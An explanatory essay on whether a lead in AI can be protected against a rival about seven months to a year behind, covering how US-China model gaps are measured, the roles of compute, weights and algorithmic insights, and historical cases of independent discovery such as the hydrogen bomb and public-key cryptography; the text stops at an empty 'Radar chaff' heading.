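# Can a Technology Lead Be Protected When the Rival Is About a Year Behind?

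## What a technology lead is and what can be restricted

A technology lead is the head start that one country or company has over another in a technology both are trying to build. The leader has to decide how much of its knowledge and equipment to keep from the rival. In 1939, for example, the physicist Leo Szilard wanted his colleagues to stop publishing their results on nuclear fission because he feared that Germany would build a bomb first. Niels Bohr objected that secrecy had no place in physics. As of December 2026, the main case is artificial intelligence (AI), where American companies build the most capable models and Chinese companies follow. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, estimated that the gap averaged seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, ranging from four to 14 months.

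A minister or chief executive whose rival is about a year behind can impose access restrictions, meaning any rules or barriers that keep the rival from the leader's chips, models or methods, or from using its products. Restricting everything would slow the leader's own research, because researchers work more slowly when they can't talk freely to one another. The rival may also discover much of what the leader hides through its own work. How strict the restrictions should be therefore depends on what the lead consists of and how the rival could close it.

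### A lead in time and a lead in capability

A lead (or gap) in time is how long ago the leader had the capability that the rival has now. If the rival's best model today matches the leader's best model from twelve months ago, the lead is twelve months. A lead in capability is how much better the leader's best model is than the rival's on the same day, measured by test scores or some other metric. The two leads rise and fall together only while progress continues at a steady rate.

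AI progress has not kept one. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In a study of the index's trend, Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. Now imagine a leader who improves at exactly those speeds and a rival who repeats every step twelve months later. With the leader's score set at 100 in April 2024, the gap develops like this:

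| Date | Leader's score | Rival's score | Gap in points | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | 100 | 92 | 8 | 12 |
| October 2024 | 107.5 | 96 | 11.5 | 12 |
| April 2025 | 115 | 100 | 15 | 12 |

The rival is always exactly a year behind, yet its deficit in points nearly doubles, because for that year the leader improves at the new speed while the rival still improves at the old one. If a different rival worked harder and was 10 points behind in April 2025, its lag would have shrunk from twelve months to eight even though its deficit had grown by two points, so it could accurately be described as either catching up or falling behind.

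Real gaps show the same thing. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best models available for public download had trailed the best closed ones since January by an average of four months, or 8 points, which is roughly the distance between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Before April 2024, 8 points was a year's progress. (The points are good for comparing speeds. They are less good for judging what a rival can actually do, and Epoch AI itself calls the ability behind the index difficult to interpret.)

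A minister who wants to know how long the country has before a rival gets today's hacking tools needs the lead measured in time, while a commander whose defences face the rival's tools tomorrow needs it measured in capability. Even a lead measured in months can be misleading, because twelve calendar months at the faster speed bring as much progress as about 22 months at the old one. The difference grows if AI speeds up AI research. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI has been doing this since roughly the summer of 2026.

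The frontier is the set of the most capable systems that exist at a given time, released or not. Because companies hold some models back, the gap between released models may differ from the gap at the frontier.

### Four things a leader can restrict

The most tangible asset is compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI models, which comes from specialised chips in data centres. A rival who has chips can train models, run experiments and serve customers. Talent, data and clever algorithms are irrelevant without enough compute, according to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from a company that competes with the Chinese laboratories it writes about. The American advantage is much larger in compute than in models. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates the compute advantage at about nine to one and describes it as a lead of several years, compared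 with a few months in research. Since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

Governments restrict chips mainly through export controls, which are legal limits on selling goods or technology abroad. These controls also cover the machines that make chips. Chips can't be copied like files, so a rival who relies on smuggling gets only as many as are smuggled in. But a rival can also use chips remotely without importing them. Anthropic cites a newspaper report that the Chinese companies Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on export-controlled chips in Southeast Asian data centres, at a time when US law restricted chip sales but not remote access. The US Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access in November 2026, according to the trade site ChinaTechNews (*The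 China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls*, 2026).

Model weights, also called parameters, are the numbers a model learns during training. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* made the best-known case for a lockdown, describes a finished model as "just a large file of numbers on a server". Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026). Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model, train it further for their own purposes and remove its safeguards.

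Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, meaning anyone may download its weights. A company that publishes weights cannot restrict them later. In a test reported by Bogaart and colleagues, Epoch AI gave another open-weight model, the Chinese GLM 5.3, some security patches for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users. The model worked backwards from the patches to the flaws and built working attacks on six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each.

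An algorithmic insight is a technique or piece of know-how that improves AI systems or makes them cheaper to build. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in the RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, sort insights by the stage at which they help. Some improve the training of a model from scratch. Examples are the transformer, which is the network design behind today's language models, and better ways of cleaning data. Others improve an existing model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people rate a model's answers, and further training pushes it towards the answers they prefer. A third group makes a finished model cheaper to run or more capable in use, for instance by having it reason step by step before it answers.

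The same insight, such as a training recipe, may exist in code, in an internal document and in an engineer's memory. Some insights can be explained in a few sentences of conversation, while others fill tens of thousands of lines of code. A rival that learns an insight can use it to build better models if it has the chips, data and engineers. As a measure of what insights are worth, the RAND team cites an estimate that the compute a language model needs to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that rate still holds, a rival whose methods are a year behind needs nearly three times the leader's compute for the same result.

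The remaining asset is use of the model. Most leading American companies keep their weights on their own servers and sell access through an app or a programming interface, so customers get answers but not the weights. A rival with an account can still use the model for its own research and save the answers as training data. To limit this, a company can refuse customers from certain countries, look for fake accounts or keep a model off the open market. Anthropic did the last of these in April 2026, when it released Mythos Preview only to selected partners.

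### What a rival gains from weights and from insights

A rival who steals a model's weights gains a working capability immediately, without doing the research. But it gains only that one model, which does not improve on its own. If a rival twelve months behind copies the leader's newest model, the lead disappears that day. The lead then grows again as the leader trains successors, and after a year the stolen model is about a year behind.

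A rival that steals an insight has nothing to run on the day of the theft, but it benefits later and repeatedly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this a "generative advantage" and give human feedback as an example. A rival that obtained that technique before its inventors published it could have made every language model it went on to train far more useful. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore consider some insights more valuable than any single model.

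The contrast is only partial, however, because weights also reveal some of the methods used to make them, and a model that can do AI research gives its holder a source of new insights.

Aschenbrenner's worst case is the theft of such a model just as AI begins to automate AI research. In 2024 he thought stealing GPT-4's weights would do little for China without the methods used to train it. If Amodei is right that AI now drives much of the progress in AI, a thief has more to gain from stealing weights in 2026 than in 2024.

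Insights also lose their value over time, because a better method may replace them or the rival may find them independently. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that an insight stays useful for anywhere from weeks to years. A leader gains nothing by keeping it secret after that.

### How a gap closes

A rival can catch up by independent discovery, reaching the same result without using the leader's knowledge. Secrecy does not prevent this. Limits on chips can slow independent discovery, because researchers find better algorithms by running many experiments, which require compute.

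Leakage is the flow of the leader's knowledge to the rival by any route, lawful or not. Examples include published papers, engineers who change employers, careless remarks at parties and stolen files.

The rival can also train its own model on the outputs of the leader's model, a method called distillation. This requires only access to the product. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts for this purpose. On 8 September 2026 the FBI and two other US security agencies made a similar accusation, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

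Finally, the leader may slow down, and it may do so on purpose. In September 2026, Amodei proposed pacing for the whole industry, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. He also said, in a passage quoted by Zilan Qian, a researcher at the institute GovAI, that if American companies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that do not slow down will pull ahead. Accidents can also slow the leader. Parrack counts failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release that together set OpenAI back by weeks to months. Restrictions can slow the leader too, so it is hard to decide whether to impose them. A rule that stops a leak may take more months off the lead than the leak would have.

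Smuggled or rented chips speed up the rival's own discoveries and let it use leaked insights. They also help with distillation, which Anthropic says requires a minimum amount of compute.

### The dispute and the order of the decision

Supporters of strong restrictions believe that without them the rival will erase most of the lead through theft. Aschenbrenner would rather see American laboratories work at 90% of their speed and keep their secrets than work at full speed and have everything stolen. He adds that a lead of one or two years, unlike one of only a month or two, leaves time to make AI safe.

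According to Aschenbrenner, who disagrees with them, opponents believe that the friction would slow American laboratories too much and that a leader who moves faster stays ahead even if secrets leak. Other sceptics doubt that a few months matter at all. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* makes that point about armed forces, which take years to absorb new AI.

To choose between these positions, a leader first has to measure the gap and find out what it is made of. It then has to estimate what the rival would discover without help, because secrecy can protect only the rest. Next, it can look for where knowledge leaks, through people, theft and publication, and judge how much a rival gains by training on the leader's models. It has to weigh those losses against how much secrecy slows its own work, using RAND's five security levels as a scale. With these estimates,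 it can calculate whether a given restriction lengthens or shortens the lead, and choose which assets to restrict. It also has to expect the rival to respond and decide what the lead is for. When Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States needed to be, nobody seemed to have a clear answer.

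## Measuring how far behind the rival is and what the gap is made of

AI researchers compare models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that a computer can mark. No single benchmark can track a lead for long, because the best models soon solve nearly all of it. In July 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, published scores for five American and Chinese models on three sets of competition maths problems. All five scored at least 95% on every set, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, beat Anthropic's Mythos Preview on one of them. The maths problems alone would therefore have shown no gap, but on a test of rewriting a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Mythos Preview 80%.

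### How Epoch AI turns test scores into months

The Epoch Capabilities Index gets around this by combining many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI collects results from its own tests, from independent leaderboards and from the companies' reports, and requires at least four benchmarks for each model. It assumes that every model has a capability C, that every benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness a, and that a model's expected score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

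expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50% on it. All the capabilities and difficulties are estimated together, so two models that never took the same test can be compared, as long as other models' scores link the tests they did take. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, gets 130 points and GPT-5, from August 2025, gets 150.

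Epoch AI then expresses the gap in months. For each day, it takes the best Chinese model available and finds the last day on which the best American model was no better, treating scores within one point of each other as equal. The gap is the time since that day. For example, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6 points. The best American models stood at about 150 until 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro with 153.5. Kimi K2.6 was therefore five months behind at release. Without a better Chinese model, the gap would then have grown by a day each day, passing six months in mid-May. Because the gap grows between Chinese releases and drops when a better Chinese model arrives, Epoch AI averages it over all days.

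This method gives an average gap of seven months for 2023 to 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. The longest gap, 14 months, ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

For 2026, Epoch AI has published the gap between open-weight and closed models, which closely resembles the gap between China and the United States because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. This gap averaged four months from January to late May 2026, but Epoch AI used a more lenient rule to calculate it. Because the scores are uncertain (the plausible range for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148 to 159), Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from random samples of the test results. It counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of the recalculations. If the open model's best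 estimate has to be higher than the closed model's, the average gap rises to six months.

The average deficit of 8 points can also be converted into months. Epoch AI found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points take about seven months. So the same models, over the same five months, were four, six or seven months behind, depending on how the gap is measured.

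The newest measurements cover narrower skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reports that in September 2026 open models trailed closed ones by about seven months on a test of reasoning about photos of IKEA furniture assembly. In October, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was as good at hacking as the best closed models had been six to seven months earlier.

### What other evaluators found

CAISI uses a simpler version of the same mathematics, in which a model's chance of solving a task depends only on the difference between its capability and the task's difficulty. On its scale, each additional 400 points of capability multiplies the odds of success by ten. In May 2026, CAISI (2026) gave 800 points to DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested, and 1,260 to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time,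 GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI concluded that the Chinese model performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old. By DeepSeek's own figures, its model matched American models that were only two months old.

The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) compared the hacking skills of AI models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On simulated attacks against whole networks, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. In 2025 the institute had measured gaps of six to ten months.

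*How far behind is open-source AI?*, a blog post by yaroslavvb, converted scores from the index published by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, into months. It found gaps of two to three and a half months for recent open models, down from nearly ten for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024. Stanford University's AI Index 2026, an annual survey of the field, called the gap between the two countries effectively closed.

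| Chinese model | Source of the estimate | American model it matched | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | DeepSeek's own figures | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | about 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Artificial Analysis scores, converted by yaroslavvb | Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI, short hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, all subjects | GPT-5 | about 8 |
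| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Artificial Analysis scores, converted by yaroslavvb | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, hacking | Opus 4.6 or Opus 4.5 | 4 to 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, all subjects | GPT-5.2 | 6 |

### Why the estimates disagree

Much of the disagreement over DeepSeek V4 Pro comes from the choice of tests. A company can train its model on problems that resemble a public benchmark, which raises the model's score more than its general ability, but it can't do this with a test it has never seen. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by 5 percentage points on a public set of real software bugs, by 16 on CAISI's unpublished test of rewriting programs, and by 17 on a largely secret set of abstract puzzles.

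A post on the forum LessWrong, *How far behind are open models?*, found the same pattern in 17 benchmarks. Open models were four to six months behind on the nine public ones and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones. Epoch AI also thinks that developers of open models tune them to public benchmarks more aggressively, so its figures probably understate the gap. CAISI fixed its benchmarks before it saw the results, which makes it less likely that the agency, which is part of the US government, chose tests that favour American models. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly.

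The evaluators also count months differently. CAISI counts from the release of the American model that performs most like the Chinese one. Epoch AI counts from the date an American model first beat the Chinese model's score. Kimi K2.6 scored slightly above GPT-5, which was more than eight months old, but Epoch AI's method put Kimi five months behind because no clearly better American model appeared until November. The two methods can therefore differ by three months even when the evaluators agree on how good the models are.

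A small difference in scores can also represent a long delay. Gemini 3 Pro's index score is only about 2% higher than GPT-5's, but American companies took more than three months to make that gain. A claim that the gap has closed may therefore mean only that the remaining difference looks small on the scale used.

### Does "about a year" fit the evidence?

The gap between released models is less than a year. Most estimates from 2026 lie between four and eight months, and seven is a reasonable single figure. That figure agrees with CAISI's results, Epoch AI's stricter calculations and the readings from September and October. Even the private benchmarks in the LessWrong post give a gap of no more than ten months.

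A year may still be right for the frontier, because American companies don't release everything they have. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners, scored 57% on a test of building attacks on the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. The best generally available model in CAISI's comparison scored 41%, and GLM-5.2 scored 21%. If both sides hold models back, the relation is:

gap at the frontier = gap between released models + months the leader holds models back − months the rival holds them back

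With a public gap of seven months, American companies would have to hold their models back five months longer than Chinese companies do for the real gap to be a year. That is possible, but outsiders can't easily check it because companies keep both delays secret.

The phrase "about a year behind" is also roughly right if it refers to progress at the old pace. The lead is only seven months on the calendar, but seven months at the recent pace bring as much progress as about 13 months did before April 2024. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *On Kimi K3* that "the months are denser now". He put Kimi K3, Moonshot AI's newer model, at least four months behind and probably six.

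The gap may be much shorter than a year, or even seven months. Before Kimi K3 appeared in July 2026, American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks* reports that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argued after the release that China had caught up. It also notes that only two American models still ranked above Kimi K3 on the Artificial Analysis index.

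Kimi K3 leads in some kinds of work. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that it ranked first when people compared web pages built by different models. But it solved only about 39% of the hardest tier of problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of expert-level mathematics, while some American models solved close to 90%.

Kimi K3 was also well behind at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested the model on 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. It never managed to run code of its own choosing, the most serious kind of attack, while the best models did so for about 20 of the flaws. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. These results and Epoch AI's readings from the autumn fit a gap of months much better than a gap of weeks.

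An unreleased Chinese model or the theft of an American one could overturn this conclusion. A leader who has to plan now would be wise to assume a lead of about seven months and treat twelve as the favourable case. A restriction that works only if the lead is a full year is risky, because its success depends on models the companies haven't released.

### How much of the gap is compute and how much is know-how

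Two rivals can be seven months apart because one has more chips or because one has better methods, and a leader would protect the lead differently in each case. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate these causes with data on 809 language models that appeared between October 2022 and March 2025. They took each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and corrected it for lucky guesses. They estimated training compute as six times the number of parameters times the amount of training text. Then they fitted this equation:

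ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(C) + δ + ν + ε

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a right answer, where y is the model's corrected score, and C is training compute. δ is the same for all models from one period and represents field-wide progress. ν is the same for all models from one company and represents its "secret sauce", such as better data or engineering. ε is the remainder, which is specific to each model.

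The estimate for β was 0.79, so ten times as much compute multiplies the odds of a right answer by 2.2, which would lift a score of 50% to about 69%. The formula 10^(δ/β) expresses better methods as a multiple of compute. Shared progress came to a factor of 7.5, so a developer in early 2023 needed 7.5 times as much compute to match a model built with late-2024 methods.

At the frontier, however, compute mattered far more than methods. The best model at the start of the period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30%, and the best at the end, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 85%. Training compute grew about 5,000-fold between them. That growth alone would have raised the logarithm of the odds by 2.9, more than the observed rise of 2.5. Shared progress added 0.7 and company know-how added 0.3. Differences between the models subtracted 1.3, because GPT-4.5 was less efficient by OpenAI's standards than Llama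 2 70B was by Meta's. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of the performance of frontier models to compute.

Among all 809 models, compute explains only 32% of the differences in score. Most of these models are small, and a skilled company can get much better results from a small model than an unskilled company can. The most efficient developers, Nvidia and Microsoft, reached the same score as small developers with about one sixtieth of the compute. Even within a single company, some models used compute 41 times as efficiently as others.

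These company advantages don't divide neatly by country. Converting the coefficients with the same formula puts Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, at about seven times the efficiency of small developers, between Google at about six and Anthropic at nearly nine. DeepSeek is at 2.3 and OpenAI at about ten, but the margins of error for Anthropic and OpenAI are too wide to distinguish either company's efficiency from that of small developers.

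The study has serious limits as a guide to 2026. It leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering and now make up the frontier. Its compute figures for large closed models are outside estimates, and the one for GPT-4.5 looks high. It is eight times Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's later Grok 4 and about 60 times its estimate for GPT-5, though Epoch's estimates are also speculative. An overestimate for GPT-4.5 would inflate the share of progress attributed to compute, but compute remained the main cause when Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the doubtful estimates. Their 80–90% figure describes how frontier models improved over time, so it can't be used as compute's share of the gap between the United States and China.

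### The compute ratio

Parrack estimates the American advantage in compute at nine to one, and the ratio of the two countries' shares of new AI compute since 2022 is about seven to one. The gap between the largest single sites is even wider. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, a ratio of about 14 to one. None of these figures measures how much compute one Chinese company can put into one model. Renting chips abroad gives a company more than the Chinese total suggests, while sharing domestic chips with many competitors leaves it with much less.

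A rough calculation shows how much of this handicap Chinese companies make up. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 24 times as much compute to train Grok 4 in 2025 as OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2023, 28 months earlier. At that rate, a ninefold increase takes about 19 months. If Chinese companies trailed in training compute by the full nine to one and used the same methods as American companies, their models would be about 19 months behind. They are about seven months behind, so something else must account for the difference of roughly a year.

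Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 appeared less than six months after GPT-5 and scored within 2 points of it on Epoch AI's index, using about a tenth of the training compute. An estimate cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues implies that better methods halve the compute needed every eight months. At that rate, the delay should have saved Moonshot AI only about 40% of the compute. The rest of the apparent 90% saving may come from better engineering, training on American models' answers, tuning to benchmarks or errors in the compute estimates, but we can't tell which from these figures.

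This calculation matters when choosing what to restrict. The American advantage in compute holds Chinese companies back, but their methods offset more than half of it. A leader that withholds chips from a rival but lets its methods spread would therefore have a much shorter lead than expected from the compute ratio alone.

### Common measuring mistakes

Companies choose which results to publish, which can make the gap look smaller than it is. Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot AI published when it announced the model, according to a count in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). A gap that widens as soon as an outsider adds tests, as happened with DeepSeek V4 Pro, suggests that the published results were selective. Running the models at unequal effort has a similar effect. Mowshowitz notes that all of Kimi K3's published scores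 come from its maximum setting, at which it typically writes far more text per problem than the American models do in similar tests. Comparing the models at equal cost or equal output length would reveal this effect.

People also mistake a single success for a reliable ability. In the test by UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps of the simulated attack, on a network with no defenders, in one of ten attempts. The most capable American models succeeded in six or seven out of ten. It is worth asking how many attempts a result is based on, because someone who heard only about Kimi K3's successful run could conclude that it had caught up.

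Epoch AI's averages of seven months for 2023–2025 and four months for early 2026 measure different gaps, so they don't show that China almost halved its lag. The earlier figure compares countries, while the later one compares open with closed models under a more lenient rule. When Epoch AI compared open and closed models over time, it found that the gap had widened slightly, from three months to four.

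Scores from different editions of the same index also can't be compared directly, because Epoch AI recalculates every score when it adds new results. Google's Gemini 3 Flash led DeepSeek-V3.2 by 8.3 points in the table from around the end of 2025 and by 4.5 points in the May 2026 table, though neither model had changed. A reader who compared the two tables would wrongly conclude that China had gained about three months.

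## Estimating what the rival would discover without help

A rival that is seven months behind overall may be three weeks from finding one of the leader's methods and two years from finding another. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term "shelf life" for the time until a rival finds an insight on its own or a better method replaces it.

Suppose a rival would need five months to work out a training method by itself, but only two months to hire an engineer who already knows it. Perfect secrecy would then keep the method from the rival for three extra months. If the rival needed only two months to find the method alone, perfect secrecy would gain nothing. The leader therefore has to estimate when the rival would succeed if nothing leaked, which it can't observe. The best evidence comes from cases where people made the same discovery independently, and from old secrets that historians can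 now date.

### How often people make the same discovery

Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 inventions that several people had made independently at about the same time. They concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place and doesn't depend on any one inventor. The sociologist Robert Merton went further in 1961, arguing that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiple. One of his examples, described in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, is the English scientist Henry Cavendish, who left many of his findings unpublished. Other people later made the same discoveries, which comes close to a test of secrecy.

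Even an inevitable rediscovery can take decades. Cavendish found in 1781 that the current through a conductor rises in proportion to the voltage, and Georg Ohm published the same law 46 years later, in 1827.

Lists like these also leave out failed attempts. Merton (1963) points out in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that we usually know who solved a problem but not how many others tried and failed. So we can't tell how many scientists, or what level of ability, it takes to make a solution likely within a given time. Merton warned governments that if they funded only one team per problem to avoid duplication, a discovery might stop being inevitable, at least for a while.

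Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews later attempts to count how often scientists duplicate each other's work. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said someone had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If they were halfway through their projects on average, the risk of being beaten over a whole project was about 2.5%. A study of protein structures, which scientists deposit before publication, found that more than one team had worked out 2.9% of the structures.

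If somebody else has a chance p of finding an idea each year, the chance that it is still undiscovered after t years is (1 − p)^t. The table applies this formula to a secret. The 2.5% rate is typical of ordinary papers, and 10% is Clancy's illustrative figure for an important idea. At the 75% rate, a rival has an even chance of finding the idea within six months.

| Chance of discovery per year | Still undiscovered after 1 year | Still undiscovered after 5 years | Even chance of discovery within |
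|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 97.5% | 88% | 27 years |
| 10% | 90% | 59% | 6.6 years |
| 75% | 25% | 0.1% | 6 months |

The differences are so large that an average rate for all of science is useless to a leader. What matters is how many people are looking for the same thing. In the protein data, the most popular group of proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, found a similar imbalance in more than 40 million journal articles. They counted papers as the same discovery if each had displaced the same earlier work in later citations. By that measure, a few discoveries had a great many discoverers and most had few. (The measure is loose, because two papers can replace the same older one without containing the same idea.)

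Clancy concludes that people are likely to rediscover an idea if they can see beforehand that it will be important. If its importance becomes clear only afterwards, rediscovery may take decades. An odd trick that nobody outside expects to work could therefore stay protected much longer than the leader's solution to a problem that every company is working on.

Isolation also changes what people look for. During the First World War, the share of scientists' citations that went to papers from the enemy side fell by 85% from its pre-war level, and the subjects of the two sides' papers diverged further each year. During the Cold War, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis spent 20 years stuck on a problem of a kind that Soviet mathematicians had studied extensively. So a rival cut off by the leader may miss many of the leader's discoveries but make some that the leader misses.

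### The two-stage hydrogen bomb

In a two-stage hydrogen bomb, radiation from an atomic bomb compresses a separate capsule of fusion fuel, which can then release far more energy than the atomic bomb. The physicist Edward Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam came up with this design for the United States in the spring of 1951. The first test, Mike, followed in November 1952, and the Bravo test in March 1954 reached 15 megatons. Soviet physicists had the same idea in the spring of 1954 and tested it on 22 November 1955.

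Each country took about 20 months to get from the idea to a test. The Soviet Union was three years behind both when it had the idea and when it tested the bomb, so the whole delay came from finding the idea. If Soviet physicists found it without help, secrecy kept it from them for three years. Historians still disagree about whether they had help.

One suspicion is that the Soviet Union got the idea for its hydrogen bomb through espionage, as it had the design of its first atomic bomb. Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea* asks how several Russian physicists could have hit at the same time on an idea that Hans Bethe, a leading American bomb physicist, considered a stroke of genius. Klaus Fuchs, a spy who had worked on the American atomic bomb, is the obvious suspect, but he last had contact with the American hydrogen bomb programme in 1946, five years before the breakthrough.

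Bethe argued in a secret 1952 history that nearly everything Fuchs knew about the hydrogen bomb was wrong and would have led the Soviet Union to waste its effort. Teller replied that the old and new designs were closer than Bethe thought and that Fuchs himself had worked on a form of compression by radiation (Wellerstein and Geist, 2017, *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*). Bethe's argument is stronger, because Soviet physicists had Fuchs's information for years and still didn't arrive at the two-stage design until 1954.

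The American tests may also have given the idea away. Hirsch and Mathews (1990), in *The H-Bomb*, argue that the isotopes in Mike's fallout could have revealed that the fusion fuel had burned under enormous compression. Bethe told them that a competent group could definitely have drawn this conclusion, and that he'd expect the Soviet Union to take about three years to analyse the debris and build a bomb. British scientists did learn the key to the design from fallout, after the United States gave them debris from the Soviet test of 1955. Their success shows that the method works, but not that the Soviet Union used it. Andrei Sakharov, the leading Soviet designer, recalled in his memoirs that he and a colleague collected fresh snow after Mike, but that a chemist poured the concentrated sample down the drain.

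Wellerstein and Geist find a plausible route to the two-stage design without either kind of help. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested the Sloika, or layer cake, a single-stage bomb made of alternating shells of uranium and fusion fuel. Its designers then struggled to make it more powerful without making it too large or too expensive. Their first drawing of the two-stage design shows a heavy box with an atomic bomb at one end and a Sloika at the other, which suggests that the idea developed from the Sloika. News of Bravo may also have helped, because the explosion was more than 30 times as powerful as the Sloika's, which gave the designers reason to think the Americans were using a different design.

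The evidence may never show whether outside information helped or misled the Soviet physicists. *Sakharov's third idea* (2012), a blog post quoting the Scientific American article, reports that no documents cover the crucial period, only three fragments of oral history. A leader can still use the case as a rough bound. The physicists would have needed more than three years alone if fallout or spies helped them, but they might have needed less if Fuchs's mistakes misled them.

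The case also shows how hard it is to judge the difficulty of one's own discovery. In 1952, Bethe thought it would be a remarkable coincidence if the Soviet project took a similar course, and within two years it had. If the fallout didn't help, Bethe, one of the people best placed to judge, had badly overestimated how long the secret would last. The Soviet Union also didn't need the secret to get a powerful weapon. The Sloika was 20 times as powerful as the Nagasaki bomb and an aircraft could carry it, whereas Mike weighed about 80 tons.

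### Public-key cryptography

Public-key cryptography is a cleaner test because no explosion revealed that it was possible. Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages had to agree on a secret key beforehand. In public-key cryptography, the recipient publishes a key that anyone can use to encode a message and keeps a different key for decoding it. James Ellis of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, showed in January 1970 that this was possible in principle. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in November 1973, based on the difficulty of finding the prime factors of a very large number. In 1974 Malcolm Williamson, also at GCHQ, found a way for two people to agree on a secret key over an open line.

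GCHQ kept all of this secret until 1997. Meanwhile, Whitfield Diffie in California had the basic idea in 1975, five years after Ellis. He and Martin Hellman published it in November 1976, along with a method like Williamson's. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found the same factoring-based method as Cocks in April 1977, about three and a half years after him.

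GCHQ had Ellis's proof for almost four years before Cocks, a newly arrived mathematician, heard about the problem and solved it within a day. Outside GCHQ, the same step took about five months, because Diffie and Hellman had said publicly that the problem was worth solving. Secrecy slowed GCHQ itself by limiting how many people could work on the problem.

GCHQ's main adversary was the Soviet Union, but American academics ended GCHQ's secret by publishing what they found. An estimate of how long a secret will last will therefore be too long if it covers only the rival's laboratories. An American AI company can also lose a secret when another American company or a university finds the same thing and publishes it.

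### Radar chaff

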